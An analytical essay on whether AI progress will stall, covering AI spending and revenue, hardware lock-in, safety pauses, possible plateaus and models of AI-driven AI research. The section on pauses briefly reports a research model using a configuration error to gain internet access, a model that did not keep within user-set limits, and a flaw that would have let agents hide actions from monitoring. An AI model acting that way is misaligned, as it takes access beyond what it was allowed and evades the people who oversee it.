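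People learn from far less text than AI models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, whereas a model trained on 36 trillion tokens takes in roughly 27 trillion words. The shortage of text is therefore a limit of one training method, just as 1,440 nanometres was a limit of the lenses and resists of 1977. Nobody has yet found a way to train a model as efficiently as a child learns.

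### Money

Extrapolating the growth of an input is an old risk. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal mining. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams thought coal output doubled every ten years. At that rate it would have risen about 4,000-fold by now, but it has risen roughly tenfold.

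Spending on AI is growing much faster than coal mining did. After their first-quarter results, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Four more years of 77% growth would multiply that by 1.77⁴, or 9.8, to $7.1 trillion in 2030. The next table compares this with growth of 40% a year. The figures for world output come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), with 2028–2030 interpolated between its projections for 2027 and 2031.

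| Year | World output ($ trillion) | Spending at 77% growth ($ trillion) | Share of output | Spending at 40% growth ($ trillion) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 126 | 0.7 | 0.6% | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 132 | 1.3 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 138 | 2.3 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| 2029 | 145 | 4.0 | 2.8% | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| 2030 | 151 | 7.1 | 4.7% | 2.8 | 1.8% |

If the four companies' spending kept growing at 77% a year, it would reach $7.1 trillion in 2030. That would be 19% of the American economy, based on an IMF projection of $37.7 trillion reported by Radio Moldova, and about the share that all private investment makes up today. By 2036, the companies would be spending more each year than the world produces. Growth must slow before then, and probably well before 2030.

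Forecasts for 2027 already imply slower growth. The four companies now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely in 2027, a rise of nearly 40%. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion for the big data-centre operators, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Other buyers' spending is growing faster, however. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX plans to spend $88 billion this year and $278 billion on data centres in 2027.

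Until recently, the four companies could pay for their data centres from their own profits. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Google, Amazon and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors' negative reaction to the third-quarter results cut the four companies' market value by about $900 billion.

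Investors are still supplying money. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But prospective buyers had become more cautious, and the valuation under discussion fell from up to $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion by November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

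Contracts make a sudden stop less likely. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Google has purchase commitments of $924 billion. A company in difficulty could still renegotiate or default, and larger commitments would mean more damage to its suppliers.

Slower spending would not stop AI progress by itself, because chips and algorithms are improving too. Chip performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as Suleyman says, the same compute does 2.8 times as much after a year. With spending up 77%, the effective compute that developers buy each year grows by a factor of 1.77 × 1.49 × 2.8, or about 7.5. If spending stayed flat, it would still grow 4.2-fold. If ability depends on the logarithm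 of effective compute, progress would then be about 30% slower. To make up the difference, algorithms would have to halve the compute needed every five months instead of eight.

This estimate may be too optimistic, since researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms, and some algorithms help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gains since 2012 to changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer. If developers stopped making their training runs larger, they would miss some of the gains included in a simple multiplication.

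### Whether users will pay for more ability

AI could stall as airliner speed did if most customers decided that existing models were good enough.

So far, customers are buying much more AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Existing customers increased their spending about ninefold on average. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year. Axios had put it near $70 billion in September, so the figure is uncertain. Business Standard reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Amazon's rose by 39%.

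Other figures suggest that demand has limits. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, though even the slower rate would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. Lower prices reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million over the quarter. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, but this is weak evidence about demand because its expenses included costly computing capacity bought at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme.

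Consumers may use AI without paying much for it. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Business Standard attributes this to users reading AI summaries instead of clicking links. Meta says its Muse model is very expensive to run and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Total revenue is also small compared with investment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, so the two largest AI start-ups together take in about $118 billion if OpenAI's figure is right. That is about a sixth of what the four big buyers plan to invest in 2026, though their data centres also serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Investing $7.1 trillion a year would eventually have to earn back at least that much. Workers receive roughly half of world output, so $7.1 trillion is nearly a tenth of what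 all the world's workers would earn in 2030. AI companies could collect that much only if their systems did a large part of people's work or made workers much more productive.

Whether customers would pay for better models depends on what they use them for. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task 35% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about as often on a task of a hundred steps. Each tenfold cut in errors allows tasks ten times as long at about the same success rate. Airlines, by contrast, gain less and less from speed, since each doubling saves only half as much time as the one before.

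Many uses of AI involve only short tasks, such as summarising a letter or answering a simple question. Once a model does these reliably, customers may prefer a cheaper one to a better one. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and says people used them more as a result. A company that earned most of its money from such customers would have less reason to train a much larger model. Demand for more capable models would then depend on a smaller group who need long projects done, such as software firms and laboratories. That group could still be enough to fund further progress, as a few large buyers of AI chips now finance most of the progress in computing.

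### Lock-in

Some parts of AI, like wall sockets, depend on shared standards. Programs send requests to a language model in a set format, and many companies have copied OpenAI's format so that customers can switch to them easily. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to databases and other tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. If thousands of companies build software around such a standard, they may keep using it long after someone designs a better one.

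But like the socket, these standards let the equipment on either side improve. A company can often switch models by changing a name in one line of code, then test whether the new one works better. Anthropic's price cuts suggest that customers can switch fairly easily. However, Financial Express reports that more than half of Anthropic's customers in the $100,000 group now use both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% in late 2025. Relying on several of a supplier's products could make it harder for customers to leave, but the supplier could still improve its models.

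Hardware is a better candidate for lock-in. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that are best at multiplying matrices, and much AI software runs only on Nvidia's chips. Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas in computing often win because they suit the available hardware. A new kind of AI that did not rely on multiplying matrices might run so slowly on existing chips that nobody would notice its advantages.

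This installed base is much easier to replace than Europe's sockets, because data-centre owners write servers off quickly. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, according to Fitzgerald, whereas the REFIT Platform expected old and new sockets to coexist for more than 75 years. Rapid growth also helps, because if chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips provide 60% of the computing power ever sold. A new design could therefore dominate within a year or two of winning most sales. Business Standard cites reports that Google's own AI chips, which differ from Nvidia's, could bring in $75 billion in 2027.

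If growth in chip sales stopped, owners would keep their chips longer and new designs would spread more slowly. Lock-in could therefore prolong a stall in AI that began for another reason, but it is unlikely to cause one.

### Pauses and regulation

Developers or governments could also slow AI on purpose, as American regulators did with tall masts and supersonic flight. In 2026, AI companies began to hold back some of their work because they worried about safety.

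In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, so that it could strengthen the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller-scale training and tests. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

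OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), ending a second pause that had lasted 11 days (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). In late September the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits users had set. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

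These delays were too short to affect the long-term trend much. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the time horizon normally doubles every seven months and OpenAI made no progress on those days, its models' horizon would be about 8% shorter than without the pauses. Other companies could keep working during the pauses.

OpenAI still trains its most advanced models without internet access and has them practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Nobody outside the company knows whether this slows the models' progress. More pauses are possible, since METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its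 safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more general promise to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Keeping that promise could become expensive, because the company now has shareholders and close to $900 billion of commitments.

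Fisher and Severini describe a 1993 argument by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, but they were brief, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

A long halt would probably require governments to impose it on every leading developer. The FAA banned supersonic speed because it could not define an acceptable sonic boom. Similarly, governments that can't measure how dangerous an AI model is may regulate training compute instead. The EU already applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it does not forbid them.

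The ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than 50 years, partly because few companies had much to gain from ending it. AI companies have much more money at stake, and some governments want military or economic advantages from AI. A serious accident could still change what voters and governments want. The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 changed bridge design within months, and the record span for a suspension bridge hardly grew for four decades afterwards.

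### How high a plateau might be

If one of these causes stops AI progress, the level at which it stops matters more for most people than the date. The fastest animal, a diving peregrine falcon, reaches about 390 km/h. Airliners levelled off at more than twice that speed, and the SR-71's record is nine times the falcon's speed. The tallest known tree is about 116 metres high, and the Burj Khalifa is 828 metres. The plateaus engineers reached in both fields did not depend on what birds or trees could do.

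AI might differ from past technologies because language models learn mostly from human writing, so they might get stuck near the level of the people who wrote it. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts limits at roughly the human level of knowledge, which this kind of argument could support. But a model that has learned from specialists in every field could know more than any one person, even if it never exceeded the best specialist in each.

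Board games also show that AI can surpass human performance when it has a way to learn besides human examples. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Chess programs have kept improving since 1997 and now have ratings around 3,600, compared with a human record of 2,882. The two scales are not exactly comparable, because the programs mostly play each other.

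AI could have large effects even if it plateaus at the human level. A company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can afford and run it all day, and every copy has the same skills. If one copy could do a month of a good engineer's work for $100, the effect on employment would be large.

None of this shows where the limit of AI's capabilities is. Aircraft fly faster than birds because a jet engine is far more powerful for its weight than muscle. Go programs could play millions of games, and the rules determined exactly who won each one. Developers have no equally reliable way to score tasks such as running a company or judging a philosophical argument, and METR found that models still do worse on work that requires judgement.

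Aircraft fly faster than birds, but machines don't beat animals at everything. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping, living on its own fat. No battery-powered drone of similar size can fly nearly as far. AI could likewise level off far above people in programming and mathematics and below them in other work, and the speed of aircraft doesn't help us predict where it will do better or worse than people.

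## Whether AI that helps build AI escapes the pattern

The strongest objection to the analogy with earlier technologies is that AI does a growing share of the work of AI researchers, whereas steel and wall sockets can't help design better versions of themselves. AI might therefore keep improving when other technologies would have stalled.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965, when he wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a recent essay, predicts that each leading AI company's effective workforce will soon grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents working to improve AI.

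Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a more precise term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stayed constant. If AI reached this point, a shortage of money or electricity would not necessarily cause a stall.

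### A model of the feedback loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the training compute needed for a given level of ability. A simple model makes its growth rate

g = cR / A^β

where R is research effort, c is a constant and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the one before. With constant research effort, progress therefore slows down.

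Feedback enters when better AI adds to research effort. Suppose R = N × A^s, where N stands for outside inputs such as people and s is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate becomes

g = cN × A^(s − β)

If N is constant, progress accelerates when s is greater than β and slows when s is smaller. The table uses β = 1 and a time of one year for the first doubling of A.

| Effect of each doubling of A on research effort | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
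|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 50 years |
| × 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| × 2.5 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 4.5 years |

In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process first.

Feedback can also speed up progress without being self-sustaining. If outside inputs grow at a steady rate n, progress settles at a rate of n/(β − s). With the feedback in the first row, that is 2.4 times the rate without feedback. AI could therefore more than double the speed of AI research, but progress would still fade once the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

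### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it takes to keep various technologies improving. In its best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Across the American economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

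If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort over that period means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. Engineers were already using computers to design chips, so the 14% already accounts for the computers' help. If each doubling had made researchers about 14% more productive than it did, the industry could have kept up its pace with the same number of researchers.

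The gap was much wider in the economy as a whole. When income grows 2% a year, it rises 29% in 13 years, and the next 29% rise takes twice as much research.

### Machine tools and chip design

Machine tools have helped make better machine tools for more than two centuries. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws. Such screws guide a lathe's cutting tool, so each accurate lathe could help make another. John Wilkinson's boring machine of the 1770s made cylinders for James Watt's steam engines, and steam engines later drove machine tools.

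Better lathes made better parts, but this loop did not lead to runaway growth because engineers had to work out how to improve the lathes, and more accurate lathes did not create more engineers. Most customers also needed only enough accuracy for their parts to fit together.

Chip-design software took over part of the design work, but it could not change the physics of current leakage, which stopped clock speeds from rising. The industry also kept needing more people, as Bloom and colleagues' figures show.

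Ray Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole accelerates because each new technology builds on earlier ones. In Fisher and Severini's description, this produces a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. The American record does not fit his argument well. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has not accelerated.

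AI differs from these precedents in how much of the research it can do. A lathe or a design program does the jobs people built it for, whereas a language model can suggest an idea, write the code to test it and analyse the results. But the work left to people would limit the overall speedup, because Amdahl's law applies to research teams as well as processors. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast.

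So far, the difference is one of degree. It would become a difference in kind if AI could do every part of the work, because a company could then add researchers by adding chips. Short of that, a tenfold speed-up would still matter a great deal. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticises the company for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

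### How much AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its research AI does, on a scale from AL0 (people work without AI) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates closely with people, but none was at AL5.

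Anthropic based the index on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records, so the models may have overstated their contribution. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no human time and AI made no difference to the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but the METR study that Zvi discusses found that the ECI scores of the company's models had been rising about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was also buying far more computing power during that period, so the faster progress may not have come from AI doing research.

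In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the AI agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

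An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much less than an hour of a person's. Asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to find out. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview.

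Programming has clearly sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Decoder reports that the extra code has created a new bottleneck at Anthropic, because people have to review it.

METR has tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already worked on this research problem for a long time. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to spend, and they made only small contributions.

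*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves a great deal of work at first, but then people have to climb for the rest. If better robots can reach higher, progress continues. The test therefore shows a limit of six particular models, and their successors may do better.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

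Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers. The first is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. They assume that both grow about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1. The second is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the ECI. The third is how many ECI points algorithmic progress adds, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

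The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 1/6.5, or 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI did not affect researchers' productivity then but has since quadrupled it, each point raised their productivity by 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

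That conclusion could easily be wrong, because 9% is an average over 16 points and the effect is probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if research effort still grew threefold.

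Other evidence suggests the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older studies that one more ECI point is worth as much as running about 16–35% more copies of the same AI. How much those copies add to research depends on how important AI labour is compared with human researchers and experiments. If a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending indicates its importance. By this method, running AI agents would have to make up at least half of research spending before the loop sustained itself.

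Companies do not publish that share. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The loop could therefore strengthen quickly, but OpenAI began using most of these agents only recently.

Two of the economists who built the model write for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimate very loose and describe it as a first draft.

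### Experiments, chips and factories

Those who doubt that an acceleration would last point out that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work besides final training runs. Even if AI agents supplied a hundred times as much labour, they would still have to share the same chips.

The effect depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two are equally important at the start, and labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays constant.

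| How research effort depends on labour (L) and computing power (E) | Gain from 100 times as much labour |
|---|---|
| Labour can replace computing power fairly easily: √(L × E) | 10-fold |
| Labour is a poor replacement: 2 / (1/L + 1/E) | Just under 2-fold |
| Every experiment needs both in fixed proportions: the smaller of L and E | None |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out which case is closest to the truth by studying how companies responded to changing prices. Their results were inconclusive.

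Computing power does seem to be scarce at OpenAI. In August the company restricted work on its most advanced models, and researchers' use of computing power on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used more on other models instead, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting, but this does not show how much the shortage slows progress.

One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. In METR's interviews about the NanoGPT contest, people said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An AI that could recognise bad ideas earlier would save computing power as well as time. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so if efficiency triples, the same chips can train three times as many models of a given ability. And companies can install better software on all their chips at once,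 whereas stronger steel did not improve buildings that were already standing.

These savings may not be enough if new algorithms work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from changes that help more as compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute. Once efficiency exceeds compute, better algorithms add nothing until companies build larger computers.

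Manufacturing is slower to change than software. AI can help design a chip, but manufacturers then take months to produce it, and a new chip plant takes years to build. Power stations and grid connections cause similar delays. AI could speed up some of this work, but only through construction firms, whose productivity has barely risen in decades.

The main reply is that better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this second loop to their model and find that the two loops together could sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. They expect the second loop to work more slowly. It is also constrained by the limit on spending unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

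### A temporary acceleration

Even if AI research started to accelerate by itself, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Some parts of the work can also only be improved so far. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

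Progress would surge, then slow again at a higher level, as with any other S-curve. It would speed up again if AI learned to improve the remaining process.

An acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. AI can improve fastest at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and those skills are enough to improve many algorithms. Running a company or treating a patient involves problems that developers often cannot reproduce inside a data centre, so models may have to learn these skills through slow and expensive experience in the real world. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common assumption that an AI better than people at everything would arrive soon after companies automated AI research.

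But an AI that is very good at research might discover how to learn such skills from much less experience. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible. People learn from far less text than today's models do, which suggests there is room for improvement.

Better measurements could narrow these disagreements. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly give some research teams more labour and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
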